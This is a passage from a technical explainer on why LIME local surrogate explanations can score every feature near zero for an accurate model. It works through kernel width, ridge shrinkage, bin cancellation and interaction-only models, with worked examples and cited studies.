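# Why a local surrogate explanation can score every input feature near zero when the model is accurate

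## How a local surrogate explanation is made and what a near-zero score means

A local surrogate explanation accounts for one output of a machine-learning model that is too complex for anyone to follow step by step, such as a neural network with millions of parameters or a forest of a thousand decision trees. An explainer program alters the input many times, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a much simpler model, usually a linear one, to those records. This simpler model, the local surrogate, only has to match the original model near that one input. Its coefficients, one per feature of the input, serve as importance scores.

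Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?* "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only outputs from the model. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers citing LIME by January 2025. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) still describes it as popular, although repeated runs on the same input can disagree.

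Sometimes every score is zero or close to it, and users of the released package have reported this even for models that classify well. A model that gets nearly every case right must be using something in its inputs, yet the scores seem to imply that nothing in this input matters. There are four possible explanations. The explainer's settings may be at fault, or a straight-line surrogate may be unable to follow the model. Several features may carry the same evidence, so removing any one of them has no effect. Or the model's output may really be flat around this input, in which case the zeros are correct. Choosing between them requires knowing exactly what a score measures, which is not quite what most people assume.

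### From one input to a list of scores

LIME first divides the input into interpretable features, which are pieces a person can recognise, regardless of what the model uses internally. It then makes perturbed samples, which are copies of the input with some features missing. A vector z′ describes each copy, with a 1 for each feature the copy keeps and a 0 for each feature it lacks. The original input's vector is all ones.

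For text, the features are the distinct words. In a 2016 blog post titled *LIME*, one of the method's developers gave the example "I hate this movie", whose altered copies include "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I movie". Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, found that the released code first draws the number of distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then draws which words. Deleting a word removes every occurrence of it.

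Unlike text, an image isn't already divided into words, so the code first splits it into superpixels, which are small patches of similar colour. It then flips a fair coin for each superpixel and, on tails, fills the patch with its average colour (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*).

LIME handles tables differently. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, explain that the code divides each numeric column into four bins holding equal shares of the training data. To make each altered row, it picks a random bin in each column and then a random value inside that bin. The entry in z′ is 1 if the new value falls in the same bin as the original and 0 otherwise. "Removing" a person's age therefore means replacing it with an age from a different quarter of the data, and even a "kept" age is replaced with a random one from the same quarter.

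The LIME package documentation lists most of the default settings, and the analyses of the code supply the rest:

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | a distinct word | a superpixel | a column's value being in its bin |
| A removed feature becomes | nothing (deleted) | the patch's average colour | a value from another bin |
| Perturbed samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | cosine, times 100 | cosine | Euclidean |
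| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |

The last two rows govern the weights. Copies that have lost most of their features say little about the neighbourhood of the original, so LIME gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the input:

π(z′) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here σ is the kernel width. The released code divides by twice the square of the user's setting ν, so σ² = 2ν², which confuses people when they compare formulas across papers. The text and image kernels are the same, because the text width is 100 times the image width and the code also multiplies the text distance by 100. Both give a weight of about 0.50 to a copy that has lost half its features and about 0.02 to one that has lost nine tenths. The table kernel is much looser and gives a weight of 0.41 even to a row that differs from the original in every column.

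Next comes the regression. The surrogate is a linear function of the ones and zeros,

g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d

and LIME chooses the w's that minimise

Σ π(z′) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + λ · Σ wᵢ²

where z is the altered copy itself, f(z) is the model's output for it (for a classifier, the probability of one chosen class), and the first sum runs over all the perturbed samples. The last term makes this a ridge regression, one that charges a price for large coefficients. The default λ is 1. Against thousands of samples with ordinary weights that price is negligible, though if the weights are tiny it can take over and pull every coefficient toward zero.

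The fit returns the intercept w₀, the coefficients, the surrogate's prediction for the original input, and a measure of fit. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) lists the ten largest coefficients for one case from an insurance-pricing model. The intercept is 0.1842. One basement category has a coefficient of 0.1935, and the other nine coefficients lie between −0.0102 and 0.0110. The intercept and these ten coefficients add up to 0.3883. The listed prediction is 0.3984, and coefficients too small for the top ten may account for the difference.

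Without the basement row, that table would be a near-zero explanation. Scores are in the units of the output, so for a classifier a coefficient of 0.01 means one percentage point of probability. When every coefficient is zero, the surrogate's prediction equals its intercept, which is the weighted average of the model's outputs over all the altered copies. This average may be far from the model's output for the original.

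The measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ π · (f − g)² / Σ π · (f − f̄)²

with f̄ the weighted average output. An R² of 1 means that the surrogate matches every sample, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant. If the coefficients are exactly zero, the surrogate is a constant, so R² is 0 too, unless the outputs do not vary at all and the fraction becomes 0/0. With coefficients that are merely small, R² can be anything. A model whose output drifts in a perfectly straight line from 0.990 to 0.991 has negligible scores and an R² of 1.

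### Three measures that people mix up

Write f(S) for the model's output when a copy keeps only the features in the set S.

The single-removal effect of feature i is f(all) − f(all except i), which is how far the output drops when only that feature is removed. Other names for it are leave-one-out and occlusion. It is probably what most people mean when they say that a feature "matters" to a prediction.

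The surrogate coefficient wᵢ is the slope from the regression above. The regression estimates it from every perturbed sample, including those missing a dozen other features along with feature i.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Start from an input with all its features removed, put the features back one at a time in random order, and note how much the output jumps when feature i arrives. The average jump over all possible orders is the Shapley value. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write it as

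φᵢ = (1/d) · Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

where the sum runs over all sets S that lack feature i, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. A popular tool named KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with the same regression as LIME, using different sample weights and no ridge penalty.

For an additive model, one whose output is a constant plus a fixed amount for each feature present, the three measures are equal. An example in the developer's blog post comes close to this. A random forest put the probability that a newsgroup message was about atheism at 0.57, and LIME gave the words "Host" and "NNTP" coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words lowered the probability to about 0.31, as the coefficients predicted (0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31). Someone who saw only cases like this could reasonably assume that coefficients and removal effects are the same.

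### The kernel as a keep probability

The three differ when features interact, meaning that the effect of a group is not the sum of its members' separate effects. The size of the difference depends on the kernel width, and for one version of LIME a simple exact formula describes how.

Suppose the explainer flips a fair coin for each feature and uses squared Euclidean distance in the weights. The squared distance between a copy and the original is then just the number m of missing features, and the copy's weight is exp(−m/σ²). That is a product: a factor of exp(−1/σ²) for each missing feature and a factor of 1 for each one present. So the weighting acts on each feature separately. Relative to "present", it discounts "missing" by exp(−1/σ²), which is exactly what a biased coin would do. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, proved the equivalence. Weighted regression on fair coin flips has the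 same solution as unweighted regression on samples that keep each feature independently with probability

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

If there is a ridge penalty, it is rescaled to match. A very wide kernel gives q = 1/2. At σ = 1, q is about 0.73, and at σ = 0.5 it is about 0.98. As σ shrinks toward zero, q approaches 1, and nearly every sample that counts is either the original or the original with one feature removed.

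Independence makes the regression easy to solve. With many samples, an intercept and no ridge penalty, the slope for feature i is the covariance of the output with z′ᵢ divided by the variance of z′ᵢ. The variance is q(1−q). The covariance is q(1−q) times the difference between the average output with the feature and without it. The common factor cancels:

wᵢ = E[f | feature i kept] − E[f | feature i removed]

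The averages cover all the ways the other features may have been changed. Marichal and Mathonet (2010) derived an equivalent result for voting games in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*. In their terms, the coefficient is the expected change in value when player i joins a random coalition of the other players.

All three measures can be derived from the coefficient. As q goes to 1, the other features are almost always present, and the coefficient becomes the single-removal effect. At q = 1/2, every subset of the other features counts equally, and the coefficient is the Banzhaf value, an older index of voting power. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a short proof. The Shapley value is the average of the coefficient over all values of q from 0 to 1, as Marichal and Mathonet also showed.

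The released code differs from this simple version. For tables, a random draw lands in the original bin only one time in four, which changes the formula to q = 1/(1 + 3·exp(−1/σ²)). With ten columns and the default width, q is about 0.27, so the typical sample retains fewer than three of the ten original bins. For images, the code keeps or removes each superpixel with equal probability, but it uses cosine distance, which never exceeds 1. The weights change slowly around the half-removed copies that make up most of the sample, and with several dozen superpixels the method behaves roughly as if q were a little over 1/2. Putting the default width of 0.25 into the formula as though distance counted missing superpixels would wrongly give a q of practically 1. For text, the code draws the number of deletions uniformly instead of flipping a coin for each word, so words are not removed independently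 and the formula is only a guide.

### Two features and three rules

The smallest useful example has two features, both present, so the input is (1,1). Removing a feature turns its 1 into a 0. The example compares three models that all output 1 for this input. The first outputs 1 only if both features are present (AND), the second if at least one is present (OR), and the third if both are present or both are absent.

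Under AND, a copy that keeps feature 1 gets an output of 1 if it also keeps feature 2, which happens with probability q. A copy without feature 1 gets 0, so the coefficient is q − 0 = q. Under OR, a copy with feature 1 gets 1, and a copy without it gets 1 with probability q, so the coefficient is 1 − q. For "both equal", the average output is q with feature 1 and 1 − q without it, so the coefficient is 2q − 1. By symmetry, feature 2 has the same scores as feature 1.

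| Rule | Output with both / one / neither | Single-removal effect | Surrogate coefficient | Coefficient at q = 1/2 | Shapley value | R² at q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 | q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| OR | 1 / 1 / 0 | 0 | 1 − q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Both equal | 1 / 0 / 1 | 1 | 2q − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With OR, removing either feature changes nothing because the other is enough, yet each feature's surrogate coefficient is 0.5 under a wide kernel. The coefficient drops toward zero only when the kernel is so narrow that copies lacking both features get almost no weight. With "both equal", removing either feature changes the output from 1 to 0, the largest possible change, yet both coefficients are exactly zero under a wide kernel. The surrogate then predicts 0.5 for the input, the plain average of the model's outputs for the four feature combinations, while the model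 outputs 1.

An all-zero LIME output therefore does not imply that deleting any single word would leave the prediction unchanged, and a prediction that no single deletion changes can still have nonzero coefficients. The same change of kernel width that produces zeros for OR removes them for "both equal".

The largest weight does not always go to the feature whose removal moves the prediction most, although *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* describes the text version of LIME this way. Suppose a model's output is 0.9 if at least one of features 1 and 2 is present, plus 0.1 if feature 3 is present. When all three are present, removing feature 3 lowers the output by 0.1, and removing feature 1 or feature 2 alone does nothing. At q = 1/2 the coefficients for features 1, 2 and 3 are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, so feature 3 gets the smallest weight even though it is the only one whose removal alone changes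 the output.

In the wide-kernel column, AND and OR also have equal coefficients and equal R², although removing a single feature has opposite effects under the two rules. The Shapley values do not distinguish them either.

An experiment by Garreau and Mardaoui confirms the AND row using the released image code. They built a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a chosen shape in a handwritten digit is bright and 0 otherwise. They then ran LIME with 1,000 samples, the default ridge penalty, and black as the replacement colour. When the shape covered parts of p superpixels, each had a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). For two superpixels that is 0.5, as in the table. For eight it would be less than 0.01, although blacking out any one of them would change the detector's output from 1 to 0.

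### Why high accuracy does not contradict a near-zero explanation

Accuracy is the share of labelled, unaltered inputs for which the model's top class matches the label. A local surrogate explanation instead uses the model's outputs for one input and altered copies of it, most of which have no label. Because accuracy and the feature scores come from different sets of model outputs, neither determines the other.

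Suppose a sentiment classifier outputs 0.99 for a favourable review and every copy of it with up to half the words removed, and 0.01 for an unfavourable review and its similarly shortened copies. It classifies both reviews correctly. If the kernel is narrow enough to give no weight to copies missing more than half their words, every feature scores zero in both explanations. The classifier is accurate because its output differs between the two reviews, but LIME measures only how the output varies among versions of the same review. Ribeiro and colleagues made this point more generally when they proposed the method, noting that a feature can be important to the model overall but unimportant around a particular input, or the other way round.

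When scores are far from zero, a model's high accuracy doesn't show that it relies on relevant features. "Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one message, LIME gave scores far from zero to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" happened to appear in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

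An accurate text model cannot have Shapley values of zero for every word in every review. Deleting every word turns any review into the same empty string, for which the model has a single output. The two reviews above have outputs of 0.99 and 0.01, so deleting all the words must change the output by at least 0.49 for at least one of them. That review's Shapley values add up to exactly this change, so they cannot all be zero. They can still be small, since 0.49 spread over 200 words is about 0.0025 per word. The constraint does not apply to LIME's coefficients, because a narrow kernel gives the nearly empty copies almost no weight. It does not apply to images under either measure, because average-colour replacement gives each picture its own blank version, which the model may still classify correctly.

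## The view that the sampling radius and other settings are at fault

The explainer's settings alone can produce a near-zero explanation. The kernel width acts as a sampling radius, and users can change it without changing the model or the input. If one width gives zeros and another gives clear scores for the same prediction, the zeros can't be due to the model alone. The ridge penalty, the number of samples and the way LIME bins columns can also turn real effects into zeros.

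### All the weight on one point

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest on a standard wine dataset with 13 chemical measurements per wine. They used LIME to explain the prediction for one wine at kernel widths of 0.1, 0.75 and 100, with binning switched off so that LIME worked on the raw measurements. At 0.1, every coefficient was zero. At the other two widths the coefficients were not zero, but the ranking of the features differed between them.

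A histogram of the sample weights showed the cause. At width 0.1, nearly all the weight was on the wine itself. The weight formula explains why. If distances are in standard deviations, a copy that differs from the original by one standard deviation in each of the 13 columns has D² = 13 and a weight of exp(−13/0.01) = exp(−1300). Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero.

That leaves a regression with one data point. Any set of slopes can fit a single point perfectly, because the intercept can make up the difference. The ridge penalty applies to the slopes but not the intercept, so the penalized error is smallest when all slopes are zero and the intercept equals the model's output. This surrogate matches the model exactly at the input but contains no information about the features.

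The result goes against the usual argument for local surrogates, that any complicated model looks simpler up close, so a smaller neighbourhood should give a better straight-line fit. Gaudel and colleagues also plotted the surrogate's R² against the kernel width for two of the wines. It never exceeded about 0.6 and didn't rise steadily with width.

### How the ridge penalty erases weak evidence

The scores disappear whenever the weight is small compared with the ridge penalty, even if it hasn't collapsed onto a single point. Tan and colleagues calculated the weights for images with 20 superpixels, a kernel width of 0.25, and squared Euclidean distance, which here equals the number of missing superpixels. A typical copy is missing ten, so its weight is exp(−10/0.0625) = exp(−160), or about 10⁻⁷⁰. (The released code has an extra factor of two, which would make it about 10⁻³⁵, still negligible.)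 Even a copy missing only one superpixel has a weight of just 10⁻⁷, while the default penalty is λ = 1.

For a single feature, the effect of the penalty has a simple form. Let z̄ be the weighted average of the feature's ones and zeros, and let

S = Σ π · (z′ − z̄)²

This is the weighted amount of variation in the feature, and so a measure of how much evidence the regression has about it. The ridge coefficient is then

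w(ridge) = S / (S + λ) × w(no penalty)

When S is much larger than λ, the penalty barely changes the coefficient. When S equals λ, the penalty halves it. When S is much smaller than λ, the coefficient is close to zero, however strongly the feature affects the model.

With independent coin flips, the same formula holds for each of many features, up to sampling noise, and S is the total weight of the copies times q(1−q), where q is the keep probability from the previous section. For n copies of an input with 20 features, the total weight averages n × ((1 + exp(−1/σ²))/2)²⁰. With 1,000 copies and λ = 1, this gives:

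| Kernel width σ | Weight of a copy missing half its features | S | Share of the coefficient that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 168 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 24 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.25 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

Suppose that removing a feature lowers the output by 0.4. Its reported score is about 0.4 at σ = 5, 0.04 at σ = 1, and 0.00001 at σ = 0.5. The score goes from informative to near zero as the width falls from 2 to 1, a range where most users would not expect trouble.

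The last two rows are averages over many runs, and a typical run is worse. Almost all of the average comes from copies that have lost at most one feature, and such copies are rare. Tan and colleagues put the chance of drawing one at about 2 in 100,000, so a run of 1,000 copies has only a 2% chance of containing any.

Their experiments are consistent with this explanation. They explained a neural network's predictions for 100 photographs, using 2,048 altered copies of each. At widths of 0.25 and 0.5, the surrogate fit was close to zero, meaning that the surrogate was nearly constant. They found the same at width 0.25 for a language model that classified film reviews. Repeated runs also disagreed at width 0.25, where the lists of the top 20 superpixels from two runs had an overlap of only about 0.4 (the number in both lists divided by the number in either), even with more than 2,000 copies.

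The order of the features changes between runs because each run depends on whichever few copies happen to lie closest to the input. Shrinkage alone would not cause that disagreement, because multiplying every coefficient by the same small factor leaves their order unchanged. The dependence on so few copies also explains why Tan and colleagues gained only a little stability by setting the penalty to zero. The scores no longer had to be small, but the regression still had almost no usable data. Giving every copy equal weight helped more.

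### Does a narrow kernel erase a linear model?

A linear model is the easiest case for a linear surrogate, and the published theory seems to contradict itself about it. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg state that every coefficient goes to zero as the kernel width goes to zero, whatever the model. Later in the same paper they prove that if the model is linear, with slope aⱼ on column j, the coefficient is

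wⱼ = aⱼ · vⱼ

where vⱼ depends on the bins and not on the kernel width. Both statements assume no penalty and an unlimited number of samples. A coefficient that equals 3 at every width can't also approach zero as the width shrinks.

The paper's own general formula settles the matter. For d columns with p bins each, and a user's width setting of ν, let c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p)·exp(−1/(2ν²)). The coefficient is

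wⱼ = pc / (c^d · (pc − 1)) × (pc · E[π z′ⱼ f] − E[π f])

As ν shrinks, pc approaches 1, so the denominator goes to zero. The bracket goes to zero at the same rate, and the ratio settles on a finite value. Expanding both parts to first order in exp(−1/(2ν²)) gives the limit:

(average output with every column in its original bin) − (average output when only column j has left its bin)

This is the single-removal effect, with bins in place of exact values, and in general it isn't zero. For a linear model it equals aⱼvⱼ, consistent with the later theorem. For a model that outputs 1 when every feature is in the same bin as the input's value and 0 otherwise, it equals 1. The claim that all coefficients vanish is therefore wrong for exact, unpenalised coefficients.

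The claim matches what users see. Its plot shows coefficients falling to zero at small widths, but Garreau and von Luxburg made it with 1,000 samples and the default penalty. With ten columns and four bins, the chance that a random row stays in all ten original bins or leaves only one is about 3 in 100,000. The limit above depends entirely on such rows, and a default run of 5,000 rows has roughly a 14% chance of containing at least one. The penalty also dominates the fit at small widths. For ten columns and 5,000 rows, the surviving share S/(S + 1) falls from 0.97 at a width of 1 to less than 0.05 at a width of 0.5.

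The scores are near zero because of the penalty and the finite sample. More samples or a smaller penalty can in principle restore them, but the number of samples needed soon becomes impractical.

### Bins that cancel

The factor vⱼ can itself be zero, and then neither more samples nor a different width will help. Its formula is

vⱼ = m(own) − (1/(p−1)) · Σ m(other)

where m(own) is the average of the sampled values in the bin that contains the input's value, and the sum runs over the averages of the other p − 1 bins. The coefficient thus compares the input's bin with all the others taken together. If some of the others lie above it and some below, their effects can cancel.

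For example, a column's values might be spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the input's value might be 1. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The input falls in the third bin, so v = 2.5 − (−7.5 − 2.5 + 7.5)/3 = 3.33. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The input falls in the middle bin, so v = 0 − 0 = 0. If the model is linear with a slope of 3, the coefficient is therefore 10 with four bins and 0 with five.

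Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment with ten such columns, a linear model, 5,000 samples and the default width. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins per column, but all ten were near zero with five, both in their formula and in 100 repeated runs. Nothing else changed, and LIME ought to handle a linear model perfectly.

LIME uses four bins by default, and an even number avoids the problem for evenly spread data, but skewed data can bring it back. Suppose the four bins of an income column have averages of 1, 2, 4 and 9, in tens of thousands. For a person in the third bin, v = 4 − (1 + 2 + 9)/3 = 0. Even if a linear model depended heavily on income, everyone in that bin would get an income score of zero at the default settings. All ten columns of a table are unlikely to cancel at once in real data, so this mechanism more often gives a zero score to one or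 two important features than to every feature.

If the exact value matters, Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using more and thinner bins, or none. Thinner bins alone don't prevent cancellation, because a value in the middle bin of 21 can still have equal and opposite neighbours. Switching binning off removes this problem, but the wine example shows that a narrow kernel can then produce zeros in another way.

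### A width that switches off one feature

The kernel width can also reduce one feature's coefficient to zero without doing the same to the others. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a version of tabular LIME that weights each altered row by its actual distance from the original, instead of by the number of bins that differ. Their model, f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, used only two of its ten inputs. At a width of 1, the coefficients for those two were about 11.4 and −4.1, and the other eight were near zero. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was also zero, although the model depends on x₂ as strongly as on x₁. The first coefficient stayed well away from zero, so this effect differs from that of very narrow kernels, which shrink all the coefficients to near zero.

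In this version, the weighted values of a column form a bell curve whose centre lies between the training average μ and the input's value ξ. A wide kernel puts the centre near μ and a narrow one pulls it toward ξ. At some width in between, the centre may land exactly on the midpoint m of the input's bin. The average value inside the bin then equals the average outside it, and a linear model shows no difference between the two. If the training data have variance s², this happens when

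ν² = s² · (ξ − m) / (m − μ)

provided that the right-hand side is positive. For a column with average 0 and variance 1, the third of the four bins runs from 0 to 0.67, so m is 0.34. An input value of 0.43 would then be switched off at a width of almost exactly 0.53.

In the released code, changing the width has no such effect on a linear model. The weights depend only on which bins match, so the averages inside the bins stay the same, and so does vⱼ. With a nonlinear model, changing the width can change a coefficient's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg found this for a model trained on wine data. Mardaoui and Garreau found it for the word "came" in a text, whose coefficient was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, on the scale where the default is 0.25. A coefficient that moves smoothly from negative to positive has to pass through zero, so at some width the feature appears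 not to matter. But it is very unlikely that every feature would cross zero at the same width, so these crossings explain why some features score near zero much better than they explain why all of them do.

### How far the default settings are from trouble

The examples so far used narrow kernels, an unusual distance measure or an unusual number of bins. Most users change none of these, so the argument that the settings are at fault depends on what the defaults do.

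The default kernel for tables is wide. With ten columns, the documented formula gives a width of 2.4 and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives √(0.75d), or 2.7, a difference that hardly matters. Gaudel and colleagues give the default as 0.75, which would be far narrower than either formula's width for their 13 columns. With 5,000 rows, S is between 500 and 600, so the penalty removes about 0.2% of each coefficient. Even with 100 rows, it would remove less than a tenth.

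Garreau and von Luxburg tested the effect of the regularization strength λ by running LIME 100 times on a linear model, with 5,000 samples and a width of 10. The results with λ = 0 and λ = 1 were indistinguishable, and they had to raise λ to 1,000 before the coefficients visibly shrank. They consider the default width satisfactory because it is far from the range in which all the coefficients vanish.

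LIME's released image code doesn't produce the weights of 10⁻⁷⁰ that Tan and colleagues attribute to its default width of 0.25. They used that width but, according to their appendix, set the distance to Euclidean, following a recommendation in the original LIME paper. The released code uses cosine distance, under which a copy that has lost half its superpixels keeps a weight of about 0.50. By Garreau and Mardaoui's formula, the weight can't fall below exp(−8), or about 0.0003, even for a copy that has lost all of them. With 1,000 copies, the total weight is around 500 and S is around 125, so the penalty removes less than 1% of each coefficient. Tan and colleagues' conclusion that LIME's usual settings can't be expected to give meaningful explanations holds for anyone who switches to Euclidean distance and leaves the width at 0.25, but it doesn't follow for the code as released.

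Users can also cause the problem under cosine distance by narrowing the kernel, as someone who wants a "more local" explanation might well do. With 20 superpixels and 1,000 copies, reducing the width from 0.25 to 0.05 shrinks each coefficient to about a fifth of its size, and the shrinkage is greater with more superpixels.

Ridge shrinkage is therefore a convincing explanation for near-zero scores when someone has narrowed the kernel or changed the distance, but a poor one at the default settings. The default bins can still hide a feature's effect in tabular data, but text and images have no bins, so their near-zero scores at default settings probably have some other cause.

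### Drawing copies near the input

A narrow radius is harmful only when the method draws copies far from the input and then gives them almost no weight. Gaudel et al. and Tan et al. both propose drawing the copies near the input and weighting them equally.

One way is to keep LIME's ones and zeros but draw each feature as present with the keep probability q, which Tan and colleagues call GLIME-Binomial. With n equally weighted copies, S becomes n·q(1−q). For 1,000 copies at σ = 0.5, that is about 18, so 95% of each coefficient remains under a penalty of 1, compared with 0.002% when LIME reweights distant copies.

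This remedy also fails at σ = 0.25. A given feature then has about a 1 in 9 million chance of going missing, S is about 0.0001, and the penalty again removes practically everything. Tan and colleagues nevertheless report their best stability at this width. The top-20 lists from different runs had an overlap of 0.95 with 128 copies and 0.998 with 1,024, compared with only 0.77 for 1,024 copies at σ = 0.5. The high figures may not mean much, because runs could agree perfectly if they had nothing to rank. For a picture with 50 superpixels, 1,024 copies drawn by the paper's formula would lose an average of 0.006 superpixels in total, so almost every copy would be the untouched picture.

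The other way is to change features partially instead of removing them. In S-LIME, which Gaudel and colleagues propose, a patch of an image can fade partly toward black, and a number in a table can move slightly by a random amount. The kernel width then sets the size of the change. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each feature at the input itself. For a smooth model the gradient usually isn't zero, so the coefficients don't shrink to zero. A similar variant from Tan and colleagues adds random noise to the input. However, S-LIME doesn't apply to text, because a word can't be 10% deleted. For decision trees and forests, whose output moves in steps, a small enough change gives zeros again.

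The gains can be large for smooth models. Gaudel and colleagues trained a logistic regression on a table of criminal-justice records, knowing in advance which features were important. LIME at its best width found 52% of them on average, while S-LIME found all of them. For a deep network that classified engine-sensor recordings, S-LIME raised average R² from 0.10 to 0.73. The R² comparison somewhat favors S-LIME, since a smooth model is nearly straight over a small region and therefore easier to fit. Finding the known features is stronger evidence, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the radius.

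### The cost of a wide radius

Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel for tabular data, which is the obvious remedy if narrow kernels cause zeros. They also describe a drawback in their earlier paper. With a very wide kernel every copy counts, so one straight line has to summarise the model over a huge range of inputs, which it can't do if the model is complicated. For photographs, Tan and colleagues found that the typical distance between LIME's copies and the original was about 0.7 times the length of the original, when each picture is treated as a vector of pixel values. An explanation fitted to such copies describes heavily damaged pictures more than it describes pictures close to the original.

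A wide radius can also cause near-zero scores, as with the shape detector in the previous section. If the shape covers eight patches of a 20-patch picture, each of the eight has a coefficient of q⁷, which is 0.008 with a very wide kernel but would be 0.48 at q = 0.9.

Narrowing LIME's kernel doesn't raise the score above 0.1 at any width, at least when distance counts missing patches. Reaching q = 0.9 requires a width of about 0.67, but the total weight of 1,000 copies is then only 0.008, and the penalty removes more than 99.9% of the coefficient. Drawing copies that keep each patch with probability 0.9 gives a score of about 0.47 with the same number of copies and the same penalty. LIME is therefore responsible for the near-zero scores in this case, but a user could not discover this by trying different kernel widths.

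### Choosing a radius

Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose the kernel width for text. For tables, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends, as a rule of thumb, making ν² comparable to the number of columns.

Gaudel and colleagues instead choose the width that gives the highest R². They tested this rule on recordings of starlight, using models for which they knew which stretches of the recording mattered. The explanation found the largest share of those stretches at about the width that gave the highest R². For a deep network, however, the best width varied greatly between inputs. It was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02 for three recordings, so one fixed setting would have suited at most one of them. Narrower kernels also make repeated runs less stable, so OptiLIME, an earlier method that they describe, looks for the best compromise between stability and fit.

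The two-feature rules from the previous section show how choosing the kernel width by R² affects zero scores. For the rule "both equal", R² is (2q−1)²/(q² + (1−q)²), which rises from 0 at q = 0.5 to 0.78 at q = 0.9. For OR, it is 2(1−q)/(2−q), which falls from 0.67 to 0.18 over the same range. Choosing the highest R² therefore gives a narrow kernel for "both equal" and a wide one for OR. In both cases, this moves the kernel away from the width at which the scores vanish.

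For OR, however, the zeros at a narrow width correctly show the effect of removing one feature, and choosing the width by R² replaces them with scores of 0.5. A user who wants to know that effect needs the narrow width despite its poor fit. They also need enough copies close to the input that the penalty can't produce the zeros on its own.

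## The view that a straight-line surrogate cannot describe a nonlinear model

For some models, the best straight-line fit has a slope of zero for every feature, even with unlimited samples and no penalty. The scores vanish because a linear surrogate has no term for what the model does, not because the sampling is flawed. For tabular data, an exact formula shows when this happens.

### What a wide-radius surrogate measures

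Suppose the kernel is so wide that every altered row has a weight of 1. As in the first section, the slope for column j is the covariance of the output with z′ⱼ divided by the variance of z′ⱼ. With p bins per column, z′ⱼ is 1 with probability 1/p, which gives

variance = (1/p)(1 − 1/p) = (p − 1)/p²

covariance = (1/p) × (E[f | column j in its own bin] − E[f])

where a column's "own bin" is the one that contains the input's value. The coefficient is therefore

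wⱼ = p/(p − 1) × (E[f | column j in its own bin] − E[f])

Garreau and von Luxburg reached the same limit by letting the width grow in their general formula. The default width comes close to this limit. For ten columns, it gives a keep probability of 0.27 instead of 0.25.

For example, a loan model's output might average 0.60 over all the altered rows and 0.75 over those in which income stays in its own bin. With four bins, the income score is 4/3 × 0.15 = 0.20. This equals the own-bin average of 0.75 minus the average of 0.55 over the other three bins.

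For a table with ten columns, the ten scores therefore depend on the model only through eleven averages, which are the overall average and one own-bin average for each column. Two models with the same eleven averages get the same explanation, however much they differ otherwise. If all ten own-bin averages equal the overall average, every score is zero.

A surrogate built from such broad averages can miss the model's local shape even when the scores aren't zero. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) compared LIME's fitted boundary with a classifier's real boundary near several data points. The fitted boundaries had similar slopes at all the points, although the real boundary ran in clearly different directions.

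### Models with only interactions

Suppose a model follows a parity rule, outputting 1 when an even number of its columns are above their medians and 0 otherwise. Holding one column in its own bin doesn't change the average output, because each of the other columns is still equally likely to be above or below its median. Every own-bin average therefore equals the overall average of 0.5, so all the scores are zero.

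If the rule uses two columns of a ten-column table, each of those two gets a score of about 0.015 at the default width, and a larger sample would only make that figure more precise. Yet moving either column to another bin changes the answer two times in three.

For words or image patches, the rule might count how many of n features are missing. If each feature stays with probability q, its coefficient is

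w = (2q − 1)^(n−1)

With two features, this is the "both equal" rule from the table in the first section. At q = 1/2, the score is zero for any n above 1. At q = 0.9, it is 0.8 for two features and 0.41 for five, so sampling the copies closer to the input moves the scores away from zero.

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) discusses another such rule besides parity, a model that outputs X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. If both columns are independent and symmetric around zero, the own-bin averages are all zero. LIME at a wide radius would then score both columns zero for every input, even though the model's output depends only on them.

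### Curves that average out

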